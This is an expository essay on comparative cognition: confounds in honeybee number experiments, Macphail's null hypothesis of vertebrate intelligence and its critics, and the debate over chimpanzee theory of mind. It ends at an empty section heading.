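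### Whether honeybees respond to number

Reid's rats passed a test they should have failed, because the experimenters hadn't allowed for how well rats can smell. There is a similar worry about the claim that honeybees can tell displays apart by the number of items in them.

Displays with more items nearly always differ in other ways too. If the items are all the same size, five of them cover more area than two. An experimenter can shrink them to keep the total area constant, but then the total length of their edges goes up. The items may also spread over a larger region, which researchers measure with the *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band would make around all of them. A display with more items usually also has a higher *spatial frequency*, meaning that light and dark alternate more often across it. A bee could use any of these cues without a sense of number.

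In 2018 Scarlett Howard and colleagues reported that bees could learn to choose the display with more shapes or the one with fewer, and that they treated a blank display as less than one. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, measured the displays from that experiment. The total black area was constant, but edge length and spatial frequency were strongly correlated with the number of shapes (0.93 and 0.92), and the convex hull was moderately correlated with it (0.44).

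MaBouDi and colleagues then trained 20 bees with the same set of cards. Ten learned to choose more shapes and ten to choose fewer, with sugar water for correct choices and bitter quinine for errors. On a test with an unfamiliar shape, the bees were right 71% of the time, which by itself would look like a sense of number. Two further tests separated number from the other cues:

- Every display had two shapes, but some displays had longer edges, a larger convex hull and a higher spatial frequency. A bee that was using number had no reason to prefer either kind. The bees followed the other cues on about two-thirds of their choices.
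- Some displays had three shapes and others had two, with all three of the other cues higher for the two. The bees chose the numerically correct display only 37% of the time.

MaBouDi and colleagues also built a simulated network of nine neurons. Seven responded to spatial frequency, one made the decision and one signalled reward or punishment. The network had no way of representing number, but it reproduced the main results of the 2018 study, including its result about zero. A blank card has no alternation of light and dark, so it falls at the bottom of the spatial frequency scale. MaBouDi and colleagues added that they were not dismissing every study of number in animals.

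In their 2026 reply, *Stimuli that fit*, Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues argue that the earlier analysis measured the cards in a way that didn't suit a bee's eyes. Bees see only fairly coarse patterns, or low spatial frequencies, which the earlier analysis had left out. When the team recalculated the properties of the cards using the range that a bee can perceive, the link between number and visual detail became much less consistent, as ScienceAlert's *Bees actually can count, new study suggests* explains. Zanon and colleagues conclude that the bees were responding to number, because a bee can't use a visual cue that it can't see. Howard and several others who worked on the original experiments co-wrote the reply. That is no reason to reject the analysis, but the reply is a defence of their own work rather than an outside check.

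The recalculation is a serious objection to the nine-neuron network, whose only input was spatial frequency, but a weaker objection to the evidence from the 20 bees' behaviour. The bees had learned to choose more shapes, yet they chose two over three in a test where edge length and convex hull also conflicted with number, so either of those cues could have guided them. Zanon told Giusti (2026), in *The Math Skills of Honey Bees*, that the bees' choices in the earlier experiments fit number better than size, shape, arrangement or occupied space. But measuring the cards again can show only which cues were available, so finding out which one a bee uses requires testing it with cues that conflict.

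*A numerical bias in honeybees*, a preprint, describes training bees to tell two items from four while number varied together with either total area and perimeter or the convex hull. In later tests, the bees relied mainly on number. Some ignored the other cues, while others switched between cues and favoured the non-numerical ones when these conflicted with number.

The two studies may differ because MaBouDi and colleagues' test set three cues against number at once, including spatial frequency, while each experiment in the preprint set fewer against it. This is a more likely reason than MaBouDi and colleagues happening to get more bees of the second kind, because their 20 bees' scores varied so little around the average of 37% that few of the bees can have favoured number. If the opposing cues explain the difference, bees can use number but don't always do so when other cues are stronger.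 A bee that chooses the numerically wrong display may therefore still be sensitive to number.

Zanon described the ability to Giusti as a quick, direct estimate of how many items are present, so even on the favourable view it isn't counting. Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues (2018), in *Counting insects*, cite evidence that bees have to scan a scene bit by bit to pick up spatial detail, and may have to inspect items one after another. If they are right, bees could fail a test that shows a display only briefly more because of how they look at things than because of what they know of number.

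### Sugar, quinine and the number four

Motivation depends on more than how hungry an animal is. Schweinfurth and Frommen mention crows and ravens that are more likely to take part in a task, and to succeed, when they know the experimenter. Orange-winged amazons, a very social kind of parrot, are more likely to take part in company than alone. An animal that wants the reward can still have little reason to be careful if a mistake has almost no consequences for it.

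Early experiments suggested that bees couldn't handle numbers above about four. Gross, Pahl and colleagues (2009), in *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, trained bees to match displays by the number of items. The bees could tell two from three, and then three from four without further training, but not four from five, four from six or five from six. A bee got sugar water for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one, so it lost only a little time by guessing.

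Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues, in *Surpassing the subitizing threshold* (2019), tested whether this mattered. They trained 22 bees to choose four shapes over any other number from one to ten. Ten bees got sugar water for correct choices and plain water for errors. The other 12 got the same sugar water for correct choices but quinine for errors. After 50 training choices, each bee made ten choices in each of four tests, with neither sugar nor quinine. These were the average scores, where guessing would give 50%:

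| Test | Reward only (10 bees) | Reward and quinine (12 bees) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 v 5 | 51.0% | 59.2% |
| 4 v 6 | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| 4 v 7 | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| 4 v 8 | 54.0% | 64.2% |

The bees trained with quinine did significantly better than chance on every test. The bees trained with reward alone did significantly better than chance only on four versus seven. Howard and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion from that result, since the same bees failed at four versus eight, which should have been easier. Only the quinine group improved significantly during training.

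The difference between the groups is smaller than "failed" and "succeeded" suggest. The score for four versus five only just reached significance (*p* = 0.046). Howard and colleagues compared each group with chance, and on any single test the gap between the groups is less than twice its standard error. The evidence for a difference is stronger when all four tests are combined, with the quinine group averaging 62% and the reward-only group 54%. If every choice were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but choices by the same bee may not be independent.

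Quinine also may not have worked by raising motivation. Howard and colleagues suggest that a penalty makes bees pay closer attention, but it may also strengthen the association between the correct display and the reward. Both groups received only water in the tests, so the quinine must have affected what the bees learned, or how they learned to look, during training. Under either explanation, bees did no better than chance at four versus five after one kind of training but could do better after another, so four was not a fixed limit on what bees can tell apart.

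The dispute about visual cues applies here too, because the quinine may have helped the bees learn some property of the displays other than number. According to *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, a methodological review, Shaki and Fischer also objected that training with both reward and punishment, without adequate testing afterwards, may have biased other number experiments by Howard's group. Howard and colleagues replied that they had used thousands of patterns and controlled for features such as convex hull, density and total area.

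### Wild chimpanzees and uncracked nuts

Some chimpanzees in West Africa use stones to crack nuts, and others that live nearby don't. Researchers disagree about whether a chimpanzee could invent the technique alone or has to learn it from others. Kathelijne Koops and colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2022, with wild chimpanzees that don't crack nuts, in the Nimba Mountains of Guinea. They left out palm nuts with stones, a bunch of palm fruit, palm nuts that were already cracked, and another kind of nut, also with stones. Parties of chimpanzees visited 35 times and explored the materials 11 times, but no chimpanzee cracked a nut. Koops and colleagues took this to be consistent with the view that chimpanzees learn nut cracking from one another.

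Claudio Tennie and Josep Call replied in 2023 that unmotivated subjects can't provide interpretable data. They also argued that if chimpanzees learn a skill like this only during a sensitive period, an experiment has to test animals of the right age. Tennie is a leading advocate of the opposing view, that individual apes can reinvent the behaviours found in wild populations.

The objection about motivation greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose that a party of interested chimpanzees had a 10% chance of discovering nut cracking on each visit, and that visits were independent. The chance of seeing no nut cracking in 35 visits would be only 2.5%, so the result would be strong evidence that the chance of discovery was lower than 10%. But on 24 of the visits the chimpanzees didn't explore the materials at all. The chance of seeing no nut cracking in the other 11 is 31%, so the result is only weak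 evidence. Some individuals were probably in more than one party, which would weaken it further.

A partial answer to Tennie and Call is that Koops and colleagues wanted to know whether nut cracking would appear under natural conditions, and an animal's interest is one of those conditions. A chimpanzee that has never seen another eat a palm nut may have no reason to think of it as food. If so, indifference may be part of why the behaviour doesn't arise in that community, and an experimenter who removed that indifference would be answering a different question. This argument supports a conclusion about what these chimpanzees are likely to invent in the wild, but not about what they are able to invent.

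The cracked nuts also offer a way to test ability. A chimpanzee that eagerly eats the kernels clearly wants them. If such chimpanzees were given stones and whole nuts for long enough, at an age when others learn to crack nuts, and still never cracked one, lack of motivation would no longer be a good explanation.

### When an animal wants something too much

Too much motivation may also cause an animal to fail. Schweinfurth and Frommen warn that it may reduce the animal's attention to detail and control over its impulses. A very hungry animal may grab the first option it sees. The failure then looks like a lack of understanding, and a researcher who suspects low motivation and offers better food could worsen the animal's performance.

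Fear can have a similar effect, because it gives the animal something more urgent to do than solve the problem. Bell and Livesey let nine brown rats find food behind a panel that smelled of peppermint, twice a day for 15 days, while a panel that smelled of vanilla had no food behind it. They then tested the rats in a slightly different apparatus, where peppermint was again the correct choice. For the first two or three days, the rats often froze or refused to come out for several minutes, and when they did choose, they seemed to ignore the odours. Some went back without collecting their food.

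Over the first 20 trials these rats did no better than nine others that had never had the peppermint training. Once they settled down, they mastered the task in an average of 68 trials, compared with 82 for the other nine. If Bell and Livesey had stopped after 20 trials, the peppermint training would have seemed to teach the brown rats nothing.

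## Task demands and Macphail's null hypothesis

An animal can see the apparatus and want the food but still fail a test, because most tests also require particular movements and some understanding of what the experimenter is doing. Macphail argued in the 1980s that such demands, along with differences in perception and motivation, might account for every reported difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. Two later experiments make his argument hard to dismiss.

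### Pushing and pulling in the trap-tube

The trap-tube is a transparent horizontal tube with food inside and a trap in its floor. An animal has to use a stick to get the food out without losing it in the trap. Researchers use the task to test whether animals understand why the trap matters, but an animal could also pass by learning a habit of moving food away from it. The usual control is to turn the tube upside down, so that the trap is above the food and harmless. An animal that keeps avoiding the trap may only be following a habit, but an animal that understands the trap also loses nothing by avoiding it.

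In early versions of the trap-tube task, the animal had to push the food away from itself. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave ten great apes a tube that let them either push the food or rake it towards themselves, and nine preferred to rake. Two orangutans and one chimpanzee consistently avoided the trap when it worked and ignored it when it was harmless, but the same three apes failed when they had to push.

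Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, use this result to show how much a small change in a task can affect an animal's performance. The result is better evidence of a task demand than the gibbons' performance with strings, because the same animals passed one version and failed the other. But seven of the ten apes didn't meet the standard even when they could rake, so either pushing was not the only obstacle or those seven didn't understand the trap.

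Using a stick may itself make a task harder. *Decision-making flexibility in New Caledonian crows, young children and adult humans* mentions a suggestion that apes struggle with the trap-tube because they have to keep track of both the tool and the food, which may overload their attention. This is harder to classify than clumsy hands, because keeping track of two things at once is arguably part of intelligence. An ape that fails for this reason may have reached a real limit, though in its attention rather than its understanding of traps.

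### Following a human hand

Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) compared self-control in 567 animals from 36 species. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, describes the two tests they used. In the A-not-B test, an animal learned that food was always in one container, and then watched the food being moved to another. If it searched the old container, the researchers took this as a sign that it couldn't resist its habit. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to reach round the side of an opaque cylinder for food, and then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. The species with the largest brains tended to do best.

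The A-not-B test measures self-control only if the animal has followed the food to its new place. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues suspected that some animals have trouble following a human hand. They gave New Caledonian crows the test before and after one of two kinds of training. Some crows watched a hand put food into a container and make other movements around several cups and lids. The rest practised an unrelated choice task that involved self-control.

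The crows with hand-tracking training were more likely to pass the A-not-B test afterwards. According to *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, they did about as well as non-human primates. The comparison with the other crows makes it unlikely that general practice with experiments, or with self-control, explains the improvement.

The experiment doesn't show that the other species in the 2014 study failed for the same reason. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, a 2025 reanalysis of the data, treats the difference as real. Monkeys and apes were the only group to score above the 33% expected by chance with three containers, and the other animals seemed to keep returning to the container where the food had been before. But an animal that had missed the move would also go back to the last place it knew the food to be. The bird average was also based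 on only three species, too few for a score near chance to be strong evidence.

The A-not-B test had other problems. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, point out that each animal had only one trial, compared with ten in the cylinder task. Choosing the middle container also counted as a lack of self-control, although it had never held food, so no animal could have formed a habit of searching it. Kabadayi and colleagues used the cylinder task instead, which doesn't require an animal to follow a hand, and found that the three bird species did about as well as great apes despite their much smaller brains.

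### Macphail's argument

Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, points out that two species can perform differently on a test without differing in intelligence. One may find the reward less attractive, see the stimuli less clearly, or have wings instead of hands. Macphail calls these *contextual variables*. We already know that species differ in such ways, whereas the experiment is supposed to establish whether they differ in intelligence. So researchers shouldn't infer a difference in intelligence until they have ruled out contextual variables.

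The next premise is that nobody had ruled them out. Macphail had reviewed research on vertebrates in a 1982 book, from simple kinds of learning to a range of more complex tasks. Reported differences between species had often disappeared when researchers changed the procedure, and the rest didn't yet have enough support. Macphail concluded that experiments had not demonstrated any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, either in the kinds of mechanism they have or in how well those mechanisms work.

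Macphail went further and proposed accepting, as the null hypothesis, that there are no such differences. The argument for this step is much weaker. Juan Delius, in a commentary on the article, compared it to tobacco companies' argument that cigarettes are harmless because nobody has proved otherwise. Andreas Elepfandt objected that if the tests were too poor to reveal differences, they were also too poor to support the claim that there were none. These objections are right, for the same reason that a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. Macphail conceded that there was still "far too little evidence" to adopt the hypothesis with confidence.

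But Macphail also had positive evidence. Fish, birds and mammals show many of the same learning phenomena, as one would expect if they share the same mechanisms. The hypothesis also led to a successful prediction. In a radial maze, several arms lead out from a centre, and an animal collects food most efficiently by avoiding arms it has already emptied. In 1981 a team reported that pigeons were worse at this than rats, and suggested that pigeons have a poor memory for places they have visited because their natural food is reliably found in the same spots. Macphail suspected that a contextual variable explained the difference. In 1985 William Roberts and Nelly Van Veldhuizen changed the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the earlier team's rats.

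The article had a hostile reception. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, quote one commentary that called the null hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* points out that the field has grown enormously since then, and that once-marginal subjects such as planning and theory of mind are now central.

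### Language and association

Macphail made one exception to the null hypothesis, for humans. They are clearly better at solving problems than other animals, and he attributed this to language. Researchers had taught apes to use many symbols, but had not convinced their colleagues that any animal could form sentences. Macphail therefore suggested that humans have the same basic intelligence as other vertebrates plus a specialised mechanism for acquiring language, and that language then improves their general thinking.

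Macphail's exception for humans seems to depend on the kind of inference he rejects elsewhere. People designed the language programmes, and apes might have failed for contextual reasons. Edmund Fantino suggested that it would be more consistent to extend the null hypothesis to humans. Macphail replied that this was implausible, because no one can think of a contextual variable that would let a dolphin learn differential calculus. His answer is reasonable, but it implies that a large and persistent difference can be convincing before anyone has ruled out every alternative. If so, the same standard should apply to differences between other species.

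Macphail also proposed that forming associations is central to how non-human animals solve problems. An animal that associates events can discover which ones cause others. Causes matter in every environment, so natural selection could have given all vertebrates much the same mechanism. Associations might even explain learning sets. A monkey could associate reward with an abstract cue, such as "the object I chose last time, when I was rewarded", which stays the same when the objects change. Macphail didn't think that all learning worked this way, and admitted that the evidence hardly justified giving association such a prominent role. The proposal's main attraction was that it would explain a lot with one process.

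This proposal is separate from the null hypothesis, since species could be equally intelligent without relying on association. Bastos and Taylor give evidence against the proposal. Newly hatched ducklings become attached to the things they first see. Ducklings that had first seen two identical objects later preferred other identical pairs to pairs that didn't match, though they had received no rewards for telling "same" from "different". This suggests that birds have abilities beyond learned associations, but not that ducks are more or less intelligent than other vertebrates.

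### Bitterman's control by systematic variation

The term "contextual variable" comes from M. E. Bitterman, a psychologist who compared learning in fish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. Bitterman recognised that an experimenter can't make such variables equal for two species. There is no way, for example, to check that a goldfish is exactly as hungry as a rat. Bitterman proposed *control by systematic variation*, which means repeating the test while changing the variable that might be responsible for the difference between the species. If goldfish fail at every level of hunger, while rats succeed at most of them, hunger is unlikely to explain the difference. The experimenter can then do the same with the type of reward, the stimuli and the response, so that none of these is an obvious explanation for all the failures.

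Bitterman's work on goldfish is an unusually thorough example. In 1942 Leo Crespi trained rats to run down an alley for 256 food pellets, then cut the reward to 16. The rats slowed until they ran more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. The usual interpretation is that they were disappointed. In 1967 Lowes and Bitterman cut the reward from 40 worms to four in a similar experiment with goldfish, and the fish didn't slow down at all. Fish that had always received four worms swam more slowly than fish that received 40, so the amount of food did matter to them.

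Bitterman first suggested that fish can't form expectations, because they learn only to respond to a stimulus and not to connect one stimulus with another. A later experiment by Bitterman ruled this out by showing that goldfish had connected colours with lines. After the fish saw coloured backgrounds paired with lines at particular angles, what they learned about one affected how quickly they learned about the other.

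Macphail argued that even the original failure might depend on context, because rats don't always show the effect either. When an experimenter weakens a sugar-water reward, rats in an alley don't run more slowly than rats that always had the weak solution. The effect appears if the experimenter measures drinking instead of running.

Bitterman replied that researchers had already tested goldfish in many ways, using pellets, worms and liquid foods and measuring how quickly the fish set off, swam, struck a target and drank. None of the competent experiments had found the effect. Toads and painted turtles behaved like goldfish, while monkeys, chimpanzees and two species of marsupial behaved like rats. Bitterman thought it at least as plausible that the mechanism had evolved in a reptilian ancestor of birds and mammals.

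Macphail suggested that goldfish might find it hard to distinguish the after-effects of different food rewards, but acknowledged that the range of rewards already tried was a problem for this explanation. By 1987, then, the goldfish's failure was fairly strong evidence of a difference between species, but it is less clear that the difference was in intelligence. Bitterman allowed that goldfish might lack something other than a learning mechanism, and an animal might learn that its food has shrunk without being disappointed.

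### Why the list of variables never closes

Macphail noted that researchers rarely used systematic variation because it takes so long. Suppose an experimenter wants to try four settings each for hunger, reward, stimuli, response and the time between trials. Changing one variable at a time requires 16 versions of the test. Trying every combination requires 1,024, and this may be necessary if, say, a fish succeeds only when it is moderately hungry and the trials are close together.

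The experimenter also has to think of the right variables. In Reid's experiments with rats and odours, nobody would have thought of dirty valves as a variable before the rats solved a problem they should have failed. However many variables an experimenter tests, a critic can suggest another. Fantino called the null hypothesis "almost inviolate in principle" for this reason. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, is more sympathetic to Macphail but also doubts that anyone could disprove the hypothesis, because no one can be sure that every contextual variable suits the species.

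One response is to use an easier task as a positive control. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, recommends keeping the objects, the response and the reward the same, and changing only the problem's difficulty. Thomas's example is the study of oddity in rats. The rats stayed at chance on the first trials throughout 300 problems but soon did better than chance on the second trials, so they could see or smell the items, make the response and learn which choice brought food.

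Macphail replied that a contextual variable can matter more for one problem than for another. In a 1966 experiment, some pigeons chose between two coloured keys, and others between two coloured food trays. The tray group made slightly more errors than the key group when learning which colour was correct, but far fewer when the experimenters repeatedly swapped which colour was correct. A researcher who used the first task as a control would have missed how much the keys hindered the key group on the second.

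This is a good objection to treating an easier task as a complete control, but failures are still evidence. A critic who blames an untested variable should name it and explain why it would affect the harder task but not the easier one. Macphail usually did this, citing later experiments that had removed a reported difference. As more specific explanations are tested and fail, the next one becomes less likely to succeed, and a researcher can reasonably conclude that a species probably lacks an ability without testing every possible explanation.

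### The ecological critics

Some critics thought Macphail was looking for the wrong kind of difference. Sara Shettleworth and David Sherry, who study how animals use learning and memory in the wild, saw intelligence as a collection of abilities, some of which evolved to solve particular problems. For example, many songbirds learn their songs, and some birds remember where they have hidden food. Macphail replied that song learning counts towards general intelligence only if it helps a bird with other problems.

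Shettleworth objected that this makes the null hypothesis true by definition. If intelligence means only the general ability to form associations, and every vertebrate can form them, vertebrates can differ little in intelligence. An animal that can learn about many aspects of the world is surely more intelligent than one that can learn about only a few, but Macphail classed this as a difference in perception. Pigeons can learn how to get food by watching other pigeons as well as by trial and error, and a measure of problem-solving ought to include both.

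On perception, Macphail replied that blind people are not less intelligent than sighted people. That is a fair reply about perception, but Shettleworth was also talking about which events an animal can associate once it has perceived them. Part of this dispute is about what to call intelligence, which no experiment can settle. But the ecological view also predicts which species should do well at which tasks. Bastos and Taylor cite a comparison of crows and their relatives in which species that hide food did better on a spatial task than species that don't, while the two groups did about equally well on a colour task. A general difference in motivation would probably have affected performance on both tasks.

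Comparing close relatives also reduces the number of contextual variables, because they are likely to have similar bodies and senses. Teschke, Wascher and colleagues (2013), in *Did tool-use evolve with enhanced physical cognitive abilities?*, gave crows a choice of two hooked canes, only one of which had food inside the hook, where pulling the cane would bring it closer. Five of eight New Caledonian crows, which use tools in the wild, learned to choose correctly within 180 trials. None of seven carrion and hooded crows did. Yet all the crows learned which of two coloured lids covered food, and the two groups learned this at similar speeds, so the carrion and hooded crows could handle a choice between two options for a food reward.

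The result is less decisive than the count of five against none suggests. New Caledonian crows may pull sticks more readily than carrion crows do, regardless of what they understand about hooks. Carrion crows are also wary of new things. Teschke and colleagues recognised that this could affect the result, so they timed how long the birds took to approach the apparatus. None of the five successful crows met the criterion on the first variation of the task, so they may have learned something specific to the original arrangement. In an earlier comparison using the same methods, tool-using woodpecker finches did no better on most of the physical problems than a related finch that doesn't use tools.

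### Do apes, crows and parrots refute the null hypothesis?

Bastos and Taylor argue against Macphail without having to rule out contextual variables one by one. Close relatives tend to perceive the world in similar ways, so it should be easier to design a test that is fair to both. If contextual variables explained all differences in performance, performance should differ more between distant relatives than between close ones. Yet apes, parrots and members of the crow family, which are only distantly related, succeed at several of the same tasks while closer relatives of each fail.

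One such task tests reasoning by exclusion. An experimenter hides food in one of two cups and shows the animal that one is empty. The animal should then choose the other. Apes and several species of crow and parrot do this readily. Some capuchin monkeys can do it too, but squirrel monkeys, rats, golden hamsters and tree shrews seem unable to. The pattern is similar when animals must follow food that moves while hidden inside a container, a task that lemurs and ring doves fail.

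Bastos and Taylor are right that this pattern would be surprising if contextual variables depended mainly on ancestry. But these variables can also be similar in distant relatives. Apes, crows and parrots all rely heavily on sight and handle objects well, with hands or a beak. A hamster is more closely related to an ape than a parrot is, but it may find a problem involving two cups on a table much stranger than a parrot does.

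This alternative doesn't explain everything. Dogs have a lot of experience with people handling food, but they have not clearly succeeded when an experimenter hides food under one of two cups and swaps the cups. The lemurs that failed to follow hidden food could follow it when they saw it move, so they could see well enough and wanted the food. Bastos and Taylor recommend including simpler tests like this in experiments as a baseline, which is essentially Thomas's idea. *Arthropod Intelligence?* gives a different kind of evidence. Monkeys learn to sort pictures faster when they need to attend to only one feature, but pigeons don't. Even if the pigeons were less motivated overall, that wouldn't explain why the simpler rule helped only the monkeys.

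The convergence is also less neat than the summary suggests. Bastos and Taylor list clear successes on the swapped-cups test only for parrots and primates. They credit only great apes and the kea, a New Zealand parrot, with judging probabilities by comparing proportions. In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?*, parrots did markedly worse than crows on the cylinder task. The question in that title is the right one to ask, but researchers are probably more likely to ask it when a parrot fails than when a hamster does.

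If researchers blame the test when a supposedly clever species fails, they may try again with a better test or never publish the result. This could create the appearance of convergence even if all the species were equally able. Suppose that every species has a 30% chance of passing any one experiment, and that ten teams test a popular parrot while one team tests a squirrel monkey. The chance of at least one success is 97% for the parrot and 30% for the monkey. If the teams publish only their successes with parrots, readers will probably see a parrot that passes and a monkey that fails.

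Nobody knows how much this has affected the real evidence. It is a less convincing explanation where many teams have tested the failing species, as with dogs, because a success would have been surprising and easy to publish. It is more worrying where a species' reputation depends on one or two experiments. The pattern across species counts against the strict claim of no differences, but it would be much stronger evidence if the same teams had tested all the species with the same baseline tasks and reported every result.

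Unpublished failures can also protect Macphail's hypothesis. Macphail insisted that only a consistent series of failures could establish a difference between species, which Thomas called unfair because journals are reluctant to publish failures. A journal had just rejected Thomas's study of oddity in rats for reasons unrelated to its methods, and both the editor and a reviewer had mentioned the negative results. The study appeared the following year, in 1988.

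## The case of chimpanzees and other minds

In the best-known reversal in comparative cognition, researchers concluded from years of failed tests that chimpanzees don't understand what others see or know, then changed their minds when chimpanzees passed a different kind of test. Schweinfurth and Frommen call the earlier conclusion a false negative and write that chimpanzees clearly have a theory of mind "if tested in the right setting". This is only partly right, because chimpanzees in the new setting passed tests of understanding what others see and know but kept failing tests of understanding what others believe.

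### Sarah and the buckets

Premack and Woodruff (1978) posed the question in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* They showed Sarah, a 14-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a man who couldn't reach some bananas. Sarah then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room before she chose, so he couldn't give hints. She was right 21 times out of 24, and all three errors were on the same problem. Premack and Woodruff concluded that Sarah understood what the man wanted and assumed that he knew how to get it.

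Sarah may simply have picked the photograph that completed a familiar sequence of events. To find out whether she thought about what others know, Premack and Woodruff showed her an adult and a four-year-old child attempting the same six tasks. If Sarah thought the child knew less, she should have predicted more failures for the child, but she predicted five successes out of six for each. Premack and Woodruff, whose paper started the debate, called this result indeterminate because Sarah had little experience with children and because, as they remembered afterwards, children of about that age can do all six tasks.

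The failures that shaped opinion came in the 1990s. In *What young chimpanzees know about seeing* (1996), Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy reported 15 studies of chimpanzees and preschool children. The chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. They preferred a person facing them to one whose back was turned, but showed no preference when one person had a bucket over the head and the other didn't. Heyes surveyed the field in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (1998) and saw no substantial progress since Premack and Woodruff.

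The bucket result looked like strong evidence because the chimpanzees succeeded when one person's back was turned. This positive control showed that they wanted the food, knew how to beg and could choose between two people. But it didn't show that they expected a person to help them find or get food, which may have affected how much attention they paid to what that person could see.

### Competing for food

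Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, replaced begging with competition, because chimpanzees usually compete for food that one animal can keep for itself. They put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. The dominant took nearly everything it could see. When a barrier hid one piece from the dominant, the subordinate tended to go for that piece. The subordinate had a small head start and had to choose before the dominant came in, so it couldn't just react to where the dominant was going.

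*Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) extended this work from what a dominant can see to what it knows. The dominant could never see the food when the subordinate chose, but it had sometimes watched the experimenter hide it. The nine subordinates got more of the food when the dominant hadn't watched. They also got more when the dominant had watched but the experimenter had then moved the food without the dominant seeing. In both comparisons, all eight subordinates whose scores differed between conditions did better when the dominant didn't know where the food was.

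In another experiment, Hare and colleagues sometimes replaced the dominant that had watched the food being hidden with one that hadn't. The subordinates got more food when competing with the newcomer, so they seemed to keep track of which animal had seen what. They did this from the start and didn't improve with practice, so they probably didn't learn a trick during the experiment.

### False beliefs

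Knowing that someone is ignorant is easier than knowing that someone is mistaken. In a typical false-belief test, a person sees an object put in one place, and someone else moves it while the person is away. The subject has to predict that the person will look in the old place. Children pass tests that require an explicit answer from about age four, and researchers have also given false-belief tests to language models.

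Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, tested knowledge and belief with the same apparatus. Two chimpanzees sat on opposite sides of a table and took turns choosing from three cups. In the knowledge test, the subject saw the experimenter put food in two of the cups, while its rival saw only one of the pieces being hidden. The rival would probably take the piece it knew about. A subject that chose second, without seeing the rival's choice, therefore had reason to avoid that cup, while a subject that chose first did not.

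The ten chimpanzees chose the piece the rival knew about on 58 of 120 trials when they chose first, and on 43 of 120 when they chose second. The difference was in the predicted direction, but it was small. When they chose second, they picked the empty cup ten more times and the other piece of food only five more times.

In the belief test, both animals saw a piece of banana go into a cup. The experimenter then lifted the banana out and either put it back or moved it to another cup, sometimes with the rival's view blocked. The rival chose first, again out of the subject's sight. The subject could then try for the banana or settle for a guaranteed piece of apple.

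A rival that hadn't seen the banana move would probably choose the old cup, leaving the banana for the subject. If the experimenter had put the banana back in the same cup while the rival couldn't see, the rival would still be right about where it was and would probably take it. Six-year-old children used this difference. The eight chimpanzees went for the banana more often when the rival's view had been blocked, but whether the banana had moved made no difference to them.

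This failure is harder to dismiss than the bucket result. The chimpanzees were competing with each other, and they had passed a similar task that only required them to notice a rival's ignorance. But the test also gave an apparent false negative with humans. Three-year-olds took no account of what the rival had seen, although much younger children do so in other tests. Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

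In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) measured where apes looked instead of what they chose. They tracked the eyes of 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans during a film in which an apelike character called King Kong hid from a man in one of two haystacks, then left while the man was away. When the man returned and walked towards the haystacks, 30 apes looked at one of them, and 20 of those looked first at the one where the man should have thought King Kong was hiding, which wasn't a significant result (*p* = 0.098). In a second film, King Kong hid a stolen stone in one of two boxes, and 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box that matched the man's belief (*p* = 0.016).

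In one version of the films, the man believed that King Kong or the stone was in the first hiding place, and in the other he believed it was in the last, so an ape couldn't succeed in both just by remembering the first place or the last. King Kong or the stone had also gone by the time the man returned. An ape that thought he was merely ignorant would have had no reason to expect him to try one place rather than the other.

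Cecilia Heyes suggested that the films might have drawn the apes' attention to the right place without the apes thinking about the man. She proposed a control with lifeless objects instead of characters. When the researchers tried this, the apes showed no significant preference for the correct place. This is only moderate evidence against Heyes's explanation, because the apes also made far fewer anticipatory looks and so had less chance to show a preference.

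A more serious problem is that the ape test copied the design of a 2007 experiment with two-year-olds, and several teams have failed to replicate that experiment's result. One of these teams, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), included two of the three original researchers and reported its attempt in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy (2019) consider whether such failures in humans are false negatives, and mention the ape result as possible support for this, because the apes saw more engaging films. But the ape result comes from the same kind of test, so it can't settle whether that kind of test is reliable.

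A little evidence also comes from what apes do, not just from where they look. In 2017, David Buttelmann and colleagues reported that apes helping a person to open a box took account of whether the person had a true or a false belief about its contents. In 2025, Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported that three bonobos pointed to hidden food sooner and more often when their human partner hadn't seen where it was. The bonobos were cooperating with a person, so apes don't always need competition to show that they track what others know, though these three had unusually long experience with people. Their pointing is evidence that they recognise ignorance, but it doesn't show whether they understand false beliefs. Apes can very probably tell who has seen something and who hasn't, but it is much less certain that they understand false beliefs.

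### Rules about behaviour

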